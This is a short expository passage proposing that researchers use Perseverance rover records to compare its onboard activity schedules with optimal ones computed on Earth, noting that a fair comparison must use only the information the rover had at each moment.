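Researchers could use Perseverance's records to make the missing comparison between the rover's schedules and the best possible ones. Each sol has only about 18 activities, so a computer on Earth might well be able to find the best schedule for many past sols and count how many more activities would have fitted. It would have to use only the information the rover had at each moment. If it were given the length of every activity in advance, it would almost always produce a better schedule than the rover, and the comparison would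 mainly measure the benefit of having that information early.
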